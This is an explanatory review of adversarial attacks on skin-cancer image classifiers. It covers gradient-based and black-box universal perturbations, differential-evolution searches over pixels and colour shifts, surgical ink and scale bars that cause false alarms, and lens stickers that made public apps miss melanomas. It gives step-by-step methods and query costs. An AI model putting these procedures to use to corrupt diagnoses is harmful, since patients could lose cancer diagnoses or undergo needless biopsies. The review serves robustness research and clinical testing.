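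Allyn and colleagues also tested whether people could see the change, which they noted Finlayson and colleagues had not done. Two observers independently examined 50 randomly chosen images. Together they correctly identified 58.3% of the altered images and 42.5% of the clean ones, about what guessing would produce. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance (a kappa of −0.22, where 0 is chance level). The margins of error are wide with only two observers and 50 images, but the result is better evidence that people can't see the change than a small ε alone.

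Another reason the team repeated the 2018 result was that they suspected an attack by experts at a prestigious university might be hard for others to carry out. They worked in the intensive care, informatics and research support departments of a hospital on Réunion, and they needed less than five hours of human labour and a personal computer with a gaming graphics card. However, they attacked their own model and deliberately did not study how an intruder would get altered images into a hospital's system.

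### When the attacker does not have the weights

Hirano and colleagues needed the victim model's weights to compute gradients, and Allyn and colleagues trained their generator against a model whose weights they had. Neither attack queries the victim model. An attacker without the weights could compute a pattern on a surrogate model, but universal patterns transferred poorly between architectures. Untargeted patterns that Hirano and colleagues computed on Inception V3 changed about 45% of other architectures' diagnoses on skin images, 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Patterns aimed at one diagnosis failed on the other architectures, which chose that diagnosis about as often as they did without an attack.

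These results are weak given that the team trained all the models on the same images, starting from ImageNet weights. An earlier study of everyday photographs found that universal patterns do transfer. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of classes, which was between two and seven in their models and 1,000 in the earlier ones.

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) showed that an attacker without medical images can compute a universal perturbation from everyday photographs instead, if the target classifier was fine-tuned from a network trained on such photographs. Fine-tuning seems to leave much of that network unchanged, including some of its weaknesses.

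### A search that uses only the model's answers

*Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) describes an attack that needs neither the model's weights nor a surrogate model. The attacker submits images and reads the probability that the model gives to each diagnosis. The attacker uses only these probabilities to build a universal pattern by hill climbing, which means making small random changes and keeping those that help.

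The search again starts with δ = 0 and a set of images. At each step, the attacker picks a random direction q, subtracts a small multiple of it from δ to get a candidate δ′, and submits all the images with δ′ added. The attacker keeps the candidate if

Σ p(C(x) | x + δ′) < Σ p(C(x) | x + δ)

where p(C(x) | …) is the probability that the model gives to its original diagnosis of image x, and the sum runs over all the images. In words, the model must have become less sure of its original answers overall. If the candidate fails this test, the attacker adds the multiple of q instead of subtracting it. If that fails too, δ stays as it was and the attacker draws another direction. For a targeted attack, the attacker keeps candidates that raise the total probability of the target diagnosis.

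Changing one pixel at a time would be slow on a 299 × 299 pixel image, so Koga and Takemoto used smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image. They used only the lowest frequencies, about 9% of the range. Earlier research had found that low-frequency patterns mislead networks more efficiently than scattered noise.

They attacked three of the skin classifiers from Hirano and colleagues' study. They ran the search for up to 5,000 steps on 1,000 images not used to train the models, with ξ at 4% for both untargeted and targeted attacks. They then measured the pattern's effect on the remaining 2,015 test images. Figures in brackets are again for random patterns.

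| Model | Diagnosis changed, p = 2 | Diagnosis changed, p = ∞ | Classified as melanoma, p = 2 | Classified as nevus, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.8% (13.6%) | 65.6% (10.2%) | 60.9% (10.4%) | 63.8% (64.8%) |
| ResNet-50 | 71.9% (11.1%) | 33.9% (8.6%) | 81.2% (10.6%) | 76.0% (66.6%) |
| VGG16 | 76.6% (5.3%) | 38.9% (3.6%) | 79.0% (7.7%) | 80.0% (72.4%) |

With p = 2, the untargeted attack was 11 to 20 percentage points less successful without access to the weights. The attacker could also raise false alarms for melanoma on most images. Hiding melanomas was much harder. The attack aimed at "nevus" had no effect on Inception V3, and on the other two models it changed the classification to nevus for only a little over a quarter of the images not already classified that way.

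Koga and Takemoto think the surplus of nevi explains this failure. Most images already have a high nevus probability, so few candidates raise the total and δ hardly changes. They propose using more images or more queries. An attacker might also run the search on melanoma images alone, which are available in public archives. Koga and Takemoto did not try this.

The errors from untargeted attacks again depended on the network. Inception V3 misclassified many lesions as benign keratoses, while ResNet-50 misclassified many as melanomas. The same procedure would therefore lead to missed cancers in a clinic using Inception V3 and needless biopsies in one using ResNet-50.

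The attack can work with fewer images. An untargeted pattern made from 100 images changed more than 50% of the diagnoses of new lesions for Inception V3 and VGG16, and about 30% for ResNet-50. With 500 images, it changed more than 60% for all three. However, the images came from the same collection as the training data, and phone photographs might have produced a less effective pattern.

Koga and Takemoto do not report how many queries they used, but each step tests one or two candidates on every image, so 5,000 steps with 1,000 images would take 5 to 10 million queries. At one query per second, this would take 58 to 116 days. Using 100 images would shorten this to 6 to 12 days but produce a weaker pattern.

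They argue that the number of queries hardly matters, because the attacker makes them once and can then use the pattern on images from any number of patients. This is convincing if the attacker can run a private copy of the program. But an online service could limit the number of images per user, charge for each one, or detect that someone has submitted the same 1,000 moles thousands of times.

### Changing a handful of pixels, or adding plain noise

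A universal pattern changes nearly every pixel slightly. Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024), in *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, instead looked for the fewest pixels that had to be altered to change the classifier's answer, with no limit on how much each one changed. Earlier researchers had misled classifiers by altering a single pixel in photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the medical images in this study measured 224 × 224.

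Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that classified lesions as benign or malignant. They took a lesion that the model classified as malignant and covered it with random noise, drawing new noise until the model classified it as benign. The noisy image looked little like the original. They then looked for a subset of the altered pixels that was enough to keep the wrong classification, restored the others, and repeated the process on the smaller set.

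To choose the subsets, they adapted differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions. It makes a new candidate by taking the difference between two members of the population, scaling it and adding it to a third:

v = x₁ + F · (x₂ − x₃)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three randomly chosen members and F is the scaling factor. The method then mixes v with an existing member and keeps the result only if it scores at least as well as that member. No step requires a gradient, but the attacker must be able to read the probability of malignancy to rank the candidates.

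In the successful attacks on skin images, the search ended with between 7 and 35 altered pixels, with an average of 18, or 0.036% of the image. The search works by reducing noise that already causes a wrong answer, and the initial noise caused one on only 64% of the 103 skin images, compared with all of the eye and chest images.

The altered images also tend to be close to the decision threshold. As the number of altered pixels fell, the probability of malignancy rose back towards 0.5, the level at which this model classifies a lesion as malignant. A clinic that used a lower threshold to avoid missing cancers would probably catch some of these lesions. The attacker must also run a new search for every photograph. Wang and colleagues do not say how many queries one search takes, but the number of altered pixels kept falling substantially over the first 400 rounds, and each round requires scoring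 new candidates.

Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, compared three attacks that use only noise: uniform random noise over the image, noise shaped by a Gaussian (bell-curve) mask, and noise confined to an anatomical region marked out with Segment Anything 2, a general-purpose program for outlining objects in images. They tested these attacks on a ResNet-50 and three sizes of EfficientNet, which they had trained on dermoscopic images and on lesion images from whole-body 3D scans.

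The noise reduced accuracy by up to 23.75% and the F1 score by up to 50%. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, and it does not count benign lesions that the model correctly clears. It can therefore fall sharply while accuracy changes little, if cancers are rare in the test set and the errors concentrate on them. These maximum losses are larger than the arithmetic for random noise on a linear classifier would suggest, and the random patterns in Hirano and colleagues' study changed at most 16.7% of skin diagnoses. Stronger noise or less stable models could explain the difference. An attacker can add random noise without access to the model's weights or probabilities, but cannot choose which way the diagnosis will change.

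### What a clinical product would reveal

A commercial classifier's weights are normally, but not always, secret. The developers of the melanoma model that Xu and colleagues attacked had put its weights online, and the algorithm in the PROVE-AI study was open source. For such a model, an attacker could use Hirano and colleagues' method to compute a universal pattern without contacting the clinic before the day of the attack.

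Probabilities are easier to obtain. Some products may show the user a percentage, while others show only a risk category or a recommendation. Koga and Takemoto state that their method needs the probabilities of all the diagnoses, but the rule for a targeted attack uses only the target's probability. A product that displayed only a melanoma percentage would therefore give an attacker enough information to search for a perturbation that causes false alarms. Displaying only "high risk" or "low risk" would hide most of the small improvements that hill climbing depends on.

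Hiding the probabilities does not rule out an attack, because some methods for attacking single images need only the predicted label. The boundary attack starts with a change so large that the model already gives the wrong answer, then reduces it step by step while checking that the answer stays wrong. It needs many queries, but a later method, HopSkipJump, needs far fewer. Koga and Takemoto left open whether a similar search could find a universal pattern. They also point out that developers might not want to withhold probabilities, because doctors use them to judge whether to trust a diagnosis.

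Real services may be harder to attack than a model on a researcher's own computer. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, tested query attacks on commercial cloud services for image classification. Recent papers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries per attack. The attacks worked less well on the cloud services, which Wu and colleagues attribute to common mistakes in how researchers had tested them. Koga and Takemoto, like Wang and colleagues, ran their searches on models they controlled, so no service could refuse their queries.

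## Shifts in colour and orientation

A digital attack depends on a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, or on exact values in a few of them, and a camera is very unlikely to produce either by chance. Du-Harpur and colleagues (2021) made this point in *Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, a letter to the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*, and looked instead for changes that could happen in a clinic. They found that altering an image's colour balance or rotation could make a convolutional network give the wrong answer when distinguishing melanomas from benign nevi.

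Colour balance varies because a camera's software multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors to make white objects look white both under a warm lamp and in daylight. Two phones may apply different factors to the same mole. A network still needs colour information because several signs of melanoma depend on it.

A mole has no right way up, and a doctor may hold the dermatoscope at any angle, so the same mole can appear at any rotation. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which helps it recognise a mole wherever it appears. But a filter responds differently to vertical and horizontal streaks, so the network has to learn from rotated examples that the angle doesn't matter.

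### How differential evolution finds a colour shift

Du-Harpur and colleagues used differential evolution, the method that Wang and colleagues later used to choose pixels. For a colour attack, each candidate can be just three numbers, one each to add to the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The attacker starts with a photograph of a melanoma and generates 20 random colour shifts, each within a set limit. The attacker applies each shift to the original photograph, submits the 20 altered images to the classifier and records the probability of melanoma it assigns to each.

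The next step is mutation. For each member of the population, the attacker picks three others, for example (+4, −2, 0), (+6, 0, −4) and (+2, −4, 0). The difference between the last two is (+4, +4, −4). With a scaling factor of 0.5, the attacker adds half of this difference to the first and gets (+6, 0, −2).

The attacker then mixes this mutant with the member it may replace, taking some values from each. If that member is (+1, +3, −5) and the attacker keeps only its green value, the new candidate is (+6, +3, −2).

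Finally, the attacker keeps whichever of the two shifts makes the classifier give the lower melanoma probability. If the old shift gave 71% and the new one gives 58%, the new one replaces it. The attacker does this for all 20 members and repeats the whole round until a shift pushes the probability below the threshold or a set number of rounds has passed.

The first shifts are scattered, so the differences between them are large and the search takes large steps across a wide range of colours. As the better ones survive, the population becomes more alike and the steps automatically get smaller.

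As in Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights or gradients. The search works equally well if each candidate is an angle of rotation, or an angle and a colour shift together. Fifty rounds with a population of 20 take 1,020 queries, including 20 for the initial population. Koga and Takemoto's search for a universal pattern took millions of queries, but that pattern had to work on many images.

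### Why a colour shift could happen by chance

The linear classifier from the first section shows why Du-Harpur and colleagues' distinction between pixel changes and colour changes makes sense. In that example, the worst pixel pattern moved the score almost 400 times as far as a random pattern of the same strength. A uniform colour shift changes only the overall levels of red, green and blue, so its effect depends on the sum of the classifier's weights for each colour. If the three sums are equal in size and each colour moves up or down at random by the same amount, one shift in eight is the worst possible, and it moves the score only about 1.7 times (√3) as far as a typical one.

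An unlucky camera setting could therefore come close to the worst colour shift, but random noise will practically never come close to the worst pixel pattern. Positive and negative weights within one colour partly cancel, so a uniform shift usually has to be larger, and therefore more visible, than a pixel-level perturbation to have the same effect. The figure of 1.7 does not apply to deep networks, because they are not linear, but the space of colour shifts is just as small for them. A tester could try every combination of 21 values per colour in 9,261 queries, without a more sophisticated search.

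A successful search proves that a harmful shift exists for a particular photograph, but not how often cameras produce it. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) summarised some evidence on this, also from Du-Harpur and colleagues, when their letter first appeared online. Accuracy fell on kinds of images that the training set did not represent, and it differed between photographs from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera. The team thought that colour balance might explain part of the difference. Phones also differ in their lenses, sharpening and compression, so the comparison does not isolate colour.

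The team also retrained the model on different data and found similar vulnerabilities, which makes it less likely that one unusual training set caused them. They recommended correcting for colour balance and rotation, taking clinical photographs in a standard way, and retraining models on the altered images.

### Tests without an attacker

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, measured the effects of ordinary variation that was not chosen to cause errors. They built research models that distinguished melanomas from nevi about as well as dermatologists did. They report most of their results for one representative model, which averaged the predictions of five networks. One test set contained 101 lesions that doctors had photographed and sent to dermatologists at a San Francisco veterans'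 hospital for a remote opinion. For this set, the team used a threshold of 20.9% melanoma probability, at which the model's sensitivity matched that of 14 dermatologists who had judged the same lesions.

The simplest test used repeat photographs. Clinics often photograph a lesion several times in one visit, from different angles or distances. Of the 79 lesions from the veterans' hospital with more than one photograph, 24 (30%) were classified as melanoma in one photograph and nevus in another, so at least one answer for each was wrong. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 41%.

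In the second test, Young and colleagues rotated the images, flipped them horizontally, and changed their brightness and contrast. At least one of these changes reversed the model's answer for 16 of the 101 lesions. Across all the test sets, the share of lesions with a reversed answer ranged from 6.5% to 22%. The dermatologists had judged only the original images, so there is no human error rate to compare with these figures.

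Young and colleagues were surprised, because they had trained the model on images altered in the same ways. Their explanation is that an image can be rotated by any angle, while training covers only a sample of the possibilities. Averaging the model's predictions over several altered copies of each test image did not improve the AUROC.

*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) provides three sets of dermoscopic images that other researchers can use for this kind of test. According to *Skin Cancer Segmentation and Classification Using Vision Transformer for Automatic Analysis*, the SAM set contains 319 unmodified images, while SAM-C and SAM-P contain artificially modified ones. Maron and colleagues separate "corruptions" from "perturbations", but they use "perturbation" to mean an ordinary image change, not one made by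 an attacker. All four networks they tested (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) were susceptible to both kinds of change.

The same group had earlier tried three ways to make skin classifiers less likely to fail after minor image changes. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) reports that all three helped to some degree without reducing performance, but that the improvement was minor on a natural test set and larger on artificially altered images. A developer who tests a remedy only on artificially altered images may therefore overestimate how much it will help in a clinic.

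More recent work examines larger differences between images. *Domänenübergreifende diagnostische Genauigkeit eines DL‐CNN* (2026), a German study, compares a network's accuracy on dermoscopic images and on clinical close-ups, which are easier to take in general practice or with a phone. In Young and colleagues' study, a model trained only on dermoscopic images performed about as well as dermatologists on photographs taken without a dermatoscope. Good average accuracy after such a large change in image type is weak evidence that the model will classify one patient's mole the same way twice.

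### The worst case and the average

Swingler (2022), in *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, distinguishes images that someone has altered to fool a particular model from images that light, weather or a poor camera has degraded. The two call for different measures. Suppose that T is a set of possible changes t, such as all rotations, and that y is the correct diagnosis of image x:

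average-case accuracy = the share of correct answers C(t(x)) = y over all images, with t drawn at random from T

worst-case accuracy = the share of images for which C(t(x)) = y for every t in T

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. In an invented example, a clinic photographs 100 lesions 20 times each, and the classifier gets 100 of the 2,000 photographs wrong. Its average-case accuracy is 95%. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of lesions it classifies correctly in every photograph, depends on where the errors fall. If they all fall on five lesions, the worst-case accuracy is also 95%. If each lesion has exactly one misclassified photograph, it is 0%, and a person who can find that photograph could get a wrong answer for any patient.

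In Young and colleagues' second test, the median change in the melanoma probability was only 1.4 percentage points, which suggests a stable model, but 15.8% of lesions in the veterans' hospital images crossed the threshold under at least one of the changes. That percentage is a worst case over the fairly short list of changes they tried. A search such as differential evolution would cover the values in between and might find more failures.

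Swingler found a sharper contrast, although his models classified everyday photographs. He applied 14 kinds of damage, in 30 increasing steps, to 590 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Removing all the colour left ResNet-50 and two other networks with an accuracy of about 80%. But a single step of gradient descent, aimed away from the right answer, was enough to change ResNet-50's answer on half the images. EfficientNet-B0 needed four steps and Inception V3 needed 22. Inception V3 also had the best average over all the kinds of damage, so a network that is more robust to damage can also be more robust to adversarial changes.

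A network that resists one ordinary change may not resist another. The ResNet-50 that tolerated the loss of colour fell to 50% accuracy when Swingler drew six or seven lines, each one pixel wide, across the image. Skin classifiers may also tolerate colour changes less well than these networks did, because a blue-white veil, unlike a banana, is not recognisable in grey.

For a given set of changes, worst-case accuracy can never be higher than average-case accuracy. A model can do well in the worst case and badly on average only if the two tests use different changes. For example, a model might withstand every perturbation within an ε of two grey levels and still fail on rotated images. A doctor would barely notice if a photograph were turned by a few degrees, but the turn can change pixel values along the edge of a mole by far more than two grey levels, which puts it outside the limit set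 by ε.

### What a clinic can learn from each measure

A clinic can use the average to estimate how many errors to expect in routine use if its images vary in the same way as the test images. A model tested on one brand of camera may have a different error rate on another. Sonune and colleagues found that many skin-lesion studies still lack external validation (a test on images from a different source) and do not report confidence intervals. A clinic can therefore seldom predict its own error rate from a published figure.

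A clinic can use a worst-case search to learn what could happen if someone tried to cause an error, or if a camera happened to have an unfortunate setting. The result depends on the limits of the search, because a large enough colour shift will ruin any photograph. The limits are most useful if they match the range of colours that the clinic's own cameras and lamps produce. A search that finds no harmful change is weaker evidence than one that does, because a longer or better search might still find one.

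The repeat-photograph test requires no special software: staff can photograph each lesion several times and count how many lesions get conflicting classifications. A conflict is a reason to have a dermatologist look at the lesion. Agreement is less informative, because the model may be wrong every time.

The model's confidence scores are a poor substitute for these tests. On the veterans' hospital images, the scores from Young and colleagues' model implied 90.7% accuracy, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. Its training images included no actinic or seborrheic keratoses, and when it misclassified these lesions as melanoma, its confidence was as high as on real melanomas. Young and colleagues suggest that a better system would first check a photograph's focus, lighting and similarity to the training images, then request a new photograph or refer the case to a doctor if necessary.

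Such a check would not stop someone from choosing among several good photographs. For the 24 lesions with conflicting answers, a person who wanted a particular diagnosis could have obtained it by submitting only the photograph that produced it.

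## Physical alterations made before the dermoscopy image is taken

A person who wants a particular diagnosis could change the skin before anyone photographs it. Kügler and colleagues (2019) studied such changes in *Physical Attacks in Dermoscopy*, which they describe as the first small prospective evaluation of physical attacks on dermoscopy systems. "Prospective" means that they collected new images for the experiment instead of using archived ones. They published the images as a dataset called PADv1.

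### A changed diagnosis in about half the cases

The networks lost 31% of their accuracy on average, and the diagnosis changed in about half of the cases. Kügler and colleagues made the alterations without knowledge of the model. The attacker they envisaged doesn't need the gradients, surrogate models or output probabilities that helped the digital attackers. An adversarial patch, by contrast, takes a long computation to produce. An attacker who could try several alterations on the target model and keep the best one would probably do better.

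The 31% loss of accuracy could be a fall in percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. A network that was right on 80% of the unaltered images would drop to 49% under the first reading and 55% under the second. Either reading is consistent with a changed diagnosis in half the cases. For example, if the networks chose between two diagnoses, both figures cover the same images, and the loss is in percentage points, then about 40% of the images went from a right answer to a wrong one and about 10% went from wrong to right, for a net loss of 31 points.

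Some of those changes might have happened without any alteration, because two photographs of the same lesion are never identical. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured this effect in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, using Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier certified in Europe. They took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions, varying only the zoom and rotation or repeating the shot. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases. That is far below one in two, but the comparison is rough because the networks differed and the Heidelberg clinic used a fixed, standardised camera system. In Young and colleagues' study, 30% of the lesions got conflicting answers from ordinary repeat photographs. Without a similar count for the PADv1 lesions, it remains uncertain what share of the changes the alterations caused.

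The sample was also small, and the networks belong to a generation that developers have since replaced, so the 31% is a poor estimate of how a current product would perform under the same attack. A clinician could see the alterations, but how much that protects a patient depends on who examines the skin. A dermatologist holding the dermatoscope would probably notice an odd mark, but may dismiss it if it resembles one that clinics make every day. If an assistant takes the picture and software sorts it, a dermatologist may never see the skin.

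### Why the stored file looks normal

A physical attack requires only a few moments of access to the skin, which the patient always has, and no access to the image file. Attackers can also alter the camera, for example with the lens stickers described in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the image file that no longer matches if someone edits the file later. This check cannot detect ink that was already on the skin when the image was taken, because the original file accurately records the ink and the code still matches. The hospital's access records would also show no intruder.

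Taking more photographs doesn't help much, because a pen mark appears in all of them and the classifier may give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing the image with the patient's skin, or with an older photograph of the same lesion, is the check most likely to help.

### Pen marks and an approved classifier

The clearest data on altered skin come from a study that did not involve an attack. Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple dye, before they cut it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the dye affected a network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device for the European market.

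The team had the network classify each of 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without marks. They then cropped the marked images by hand to leave little except the lesion. According to *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which reuses the images, the team drew some of the marks on the skin and photographed the lesion again, but added others electronically, so the experiment was only partly physical. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

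| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Nevi flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

With the marks present, the network wrongly flagged 41 more nevi and caught one more melanoma. Overall accuracy fell from 86% to 55%, and the entire loss came from false alarms. The drop of 31 percentage points matches Kügler and colleagues' average by coincidence, but such an average can conceal whether the added errors are false alarms or missed melanomas.

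The AUROC fell much less than the specificity did. The marks raised the scores of most lesions, so many nevi crossed the threshold while the melanomas still tended to rank above them. If every image had the same marks, a clinic could recover much of the specificity by raising the threshold. But only some lesions have marks, and a threshold high enough for those would miss melanomas among the unmarked ones.

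Cropping the marked images reduced the false alarms to 3, fewer than the 17 on the unmarked images. Something else around the lesions may have been misleading the network, or the network may have done better when the lesion filled more of the picture. Cropping would not help against ink on the lesion itself.

The study included only 23 melanomas, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the marked images runs from 85.7% to 100%, so the true sensitivity with marks could be lower than the sensitivity measured without them. The evidence for a fall in specificity is much stronger, because the intervals for marked and unmarked nevi are far apart.

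### Scale bars from six manufacturers

Many dermoscopic images contain a ruler or scale bar for judging a lesion's size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) superimposed each of six bars of different makes on images of 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas). They submitted these and the unaltered images, 910 in total, to Moleanalyzer-pro.

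Without a bar, the product correctly classified 87.0% of the melanomas (sensitivity) and 87.9% of the nevi (specificity). Four of the six bars significantly reduced specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the product flagged all 107 nevi as melanoma. No bar significantly changed sensitivity, which never rose above 95.7%. Even with the bar that made it flag every nevus, the product therefore missed at least one melanoma, which must have scored lower than all the nevi. Two bars significantly reduced the AUROC, one of them to 0.520, which is hardly better than guessing.

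These bars were digital, but an adhesive ruler on the skin would add a similar object to the photograph. An attacker would have to find out which design works, since two of the six did not significantly reduce specificity. Averages over different alterations can also be misleading, because the mean effect of the six bars would describe neither the one that ruined the product's specificity nor those that barely affected it.

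### How ink becomes a sign of cancer

None of this requires a flaw in the training procedure. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that rulers are associated with cancer in the archives because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. Surgical ink has a similar association because surgeons mark what they plan to remove. In the ISIC images examined in *ICON decomposition* (2026), the presence of a ruler had a correlation of 0.18 with melanoma. This is weak (a perfect correlation would be 1), but a network can use any feature that improves its predictions.

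The effect on a simple classifier can be worked out exactly. Let z be 1 if an image contains a mark and 0 if it does not, and let w be the weight that the classifier gives to z. After each training image, the computer changes the weight as follows:

w ← w − η(p − y)z

Here p is the predicted probability of melanoma, y is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a nevus, and η is a small step size. Unmarked images do not change w because z is 0. A marked melanoma raises w, since p is less than 1, and a marked nevus lowers it. The weight settles when the average prediction for marked images equals the share of them that are melanomas.

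Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the marked training images show melanoma but only 20% of the unmarked ones do. The odds of melanoma are then 4 to 1 with a mark and 1 to 4 without, so a mark multiplies the odds by 16. If marks are otherwise unrelated to how a lesion looks, w, the amount a mark adds to the score, will be the natural logarithm of 16, or about 2.8. A nevus that scores −2 without a mark has a predicted melanoma probability of 12%. Ink beside it raises the score to about 0.8 and the probability to 68%. A melanoma that already scored 2 goes from 88% to 99%, so its diagnosis stays the same. Winkler and colleagues found the same pattern in the approved network, with many new false alarms and almost no change among the melanomas.

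A deep network receives only pixels, so it has to learn to detect marks such as ink and rulers from them. This is easier than judging an irregular border, because purple ink has a colour that skin seldom has and the lines on a ruler are straight and evenly spaced. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a skin-lesion model in which a single unit had learned to respond to measurement scale bars. The model used the bar slightly more as evidence for melanoma than for the other class.

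A test on images from the same archive will not expose the shortcut, because the ruler predicts melanoma there too and using it raises the score. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) lists rulers, colour markers, staining and dark borders among the features that inflate performance in this way. Performance drops when the correlation no longer holds, for example in a clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole.

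A correlation between marks and a model's answers does not show that the marks influenced the model, because the marked lesions may really be more suspicious. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, demonstrated this problem with synthetic images. They trained models to associate a misleading feature with one answer, then examined them on images in which it went with the other. A correlation-based method identified the direction of the feature's effect in 18% of 60 tests, while their own method, which uses gradients inside the model, did so in 92%.

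Winkler and colleagues' paired images avoid this difficulty because only the ink differs between them. They also made heat maps from the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, the same kind of calculation that an attacker uses, and these linked the blue markings to the false alarms. They suggest that a predominance of marks among the melanoma training images may have taught the network to associate ink with melanoma, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis about this product. They advise clinics to avoid skin markings in images meant for such a network, and their later paper gives the same advice about scale bars unless the product has specific measures against them.

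### Objects that suggest a benign lesion

Pen marks and scale bars mostly cause false alarms. A classifier can also miss a cancer if the image contains an object that appeared mainly in benign training images, though the evidence for this comes from research models.

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) summarises an experiment by Nauta and colleagues (2022) on classifiers trained with ISIC images, in which coloured patches occurred only beside benign lesions. The classifier based its benign predictions partly on the patches. When the researchers digitally inserted patches into images of malignant lesions, misdiagnoses increased significantly. The experiment does not show whether a real sticker would work as well under a clinic's lighting. However, an attacker could use a sticker without computing anything if they knew about this pattern in the public training images.

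The model examined with SemanticLens also relied strongly on blue plasters and reddened skin as evidence against melanoma. *ICON decomposition* reports a correlation of 0.22 between red colour and benign nevi in the ISIC images, which could explain the second association. A doctor would be unlikely to find a plaster beside a mole suspicious. The SemanticLens analysis measured how much the model used these features, but did not test how many melanomas the model would miss if someone added them.

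The choice of dermatoscope may bias a classifier even if no one alters the skin or the image file. Some instruments darken the corners of an image because the lens and contact plate block light from the edge of the sensor. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* cites a finding that dark corners covering a large part of the image biased classification towards melanoma.

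## Stickers on the camera lens of three skin-cancer apps

A sticker on the camera lens affects every photograph the camera takes, whereas an alteration to the skin has to be repeated for each lesion. Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, put nearly transparent stickers with a pattern of coloured dots on the cameras of two tablets and tested three skin-cancer apps that the public could download, rather than research models. The apps missed more melanomas with most of the stickers than with a clean lens, but the size of the increase is less certain than the headline success rate of 50–80% suggests.

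### How dots on a lens change a photograph

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, introduced this kind of attack on classifiers of everyday objects. A camera focuses on the object in front of it, so a dot on the lens is much too close to look sharp. It appears in the photograph as a soft, translucent spot. Under such a spot, each pixel value becomes a mixture of the scene and the dot's colour:

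new value = (1 − α) × x + α × γ

Here x is the original pixel value, γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity, which is highest at the centre and fades towards the edge. In an invented example, if the opacity is 10%, the original value is 0.6 and the dot's value is 0.1, the new value is 0.55. This drop of about 13 grey levels is more than Hirano and colleagues allowed any pixel in their universal perturbations, but it is spread so smoothly that it may pass for dust or a smudge.

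Because of the optics, a dot on the lens can only produce a broad blur, whereas PGD can set neighbouring pixels to quite different values. A smaller dot makes the blur fainter but not sharper. Koga and Takemoto had already shown that smooth patterns can mislead skin classifiers, using a search limited to low-frequency waves.

The attacker's task is to choose where the dots go and what colours they have. If π(x) is image x with the dots added, y its correct label and t the wrong label that the attacker wants, Li and colleagues looked for the dots that maximise

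Σ [L(θ, π(x), y) − L(θ, π(x), t)]

over many images of the same kind of object. The first term rewards dots that make the right answer less likely, and the second rewards dots that make the chosen wrong answer more likely. Li and colleagues had white-box access to their target, a ResNet-50. They first photographed real dots and then restricted the search to spots like those the camera had recorded. Without this restriction they found a pattern that turned 83% of street signs into "projector", but its dots were too opaque to go unnoticed and had colours that a sticker could not reproduce. With the restriction and six dots, the network classified 36% of keyboard images as a computer mouse.

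The attack also worked through a real lens. Li and colleagues filmed a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug from many angles, using five stickers, each designed to produce a particular wrong label. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 52% of the frames and the correct one in 27%. Each video shows a single object, so a thousand frames are much weaker evidence than a thousand objects would be. But the network has 1,000 possible labels, and a dirty lens alone would hardly make it label a street sign "guitar pick" in 605 frames out of 1,000.

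### Patterns from eleven surrogate models

Oda and Takemoto had no access to the apps' weights, so they computed their patterns on surrogate networks. They trained 11 networks on 7,000 of the 10,015 images in the ISIC 2018 dataset, which has the same images as HAM10000, and kept the other 3,015 for testing. Nine were convolutional networks, some small enough for a phone. The other two, ViT-Small-16 and ViT-Base-16, were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. All 11 classified between 84.0% and 90.2% of the clean test images correctly.

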